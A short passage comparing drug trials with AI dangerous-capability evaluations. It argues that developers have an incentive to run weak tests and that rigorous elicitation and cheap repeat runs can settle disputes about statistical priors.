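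Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A drug company normally has to show that its product works, so a small or careless trial often hurts its case. An AI developer that only has to report finding no dangerous capability benefits from a weak test. Copying the FDA's paperwork would not change that. The developer would also have to show, with enough attempts and serious capability elicitation, that a dangerous pass rate is improbable even under a prior that makes one likely.

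Drug companies most often propose informative priors for children's medicines and rare diseases, where patients are scarce. AI evaluators have a big advantage over drug regulators because they can often repeat a test within days. With plenty of suitable tasks and a modest budget, they can settle an argument about the prior by running the model again.
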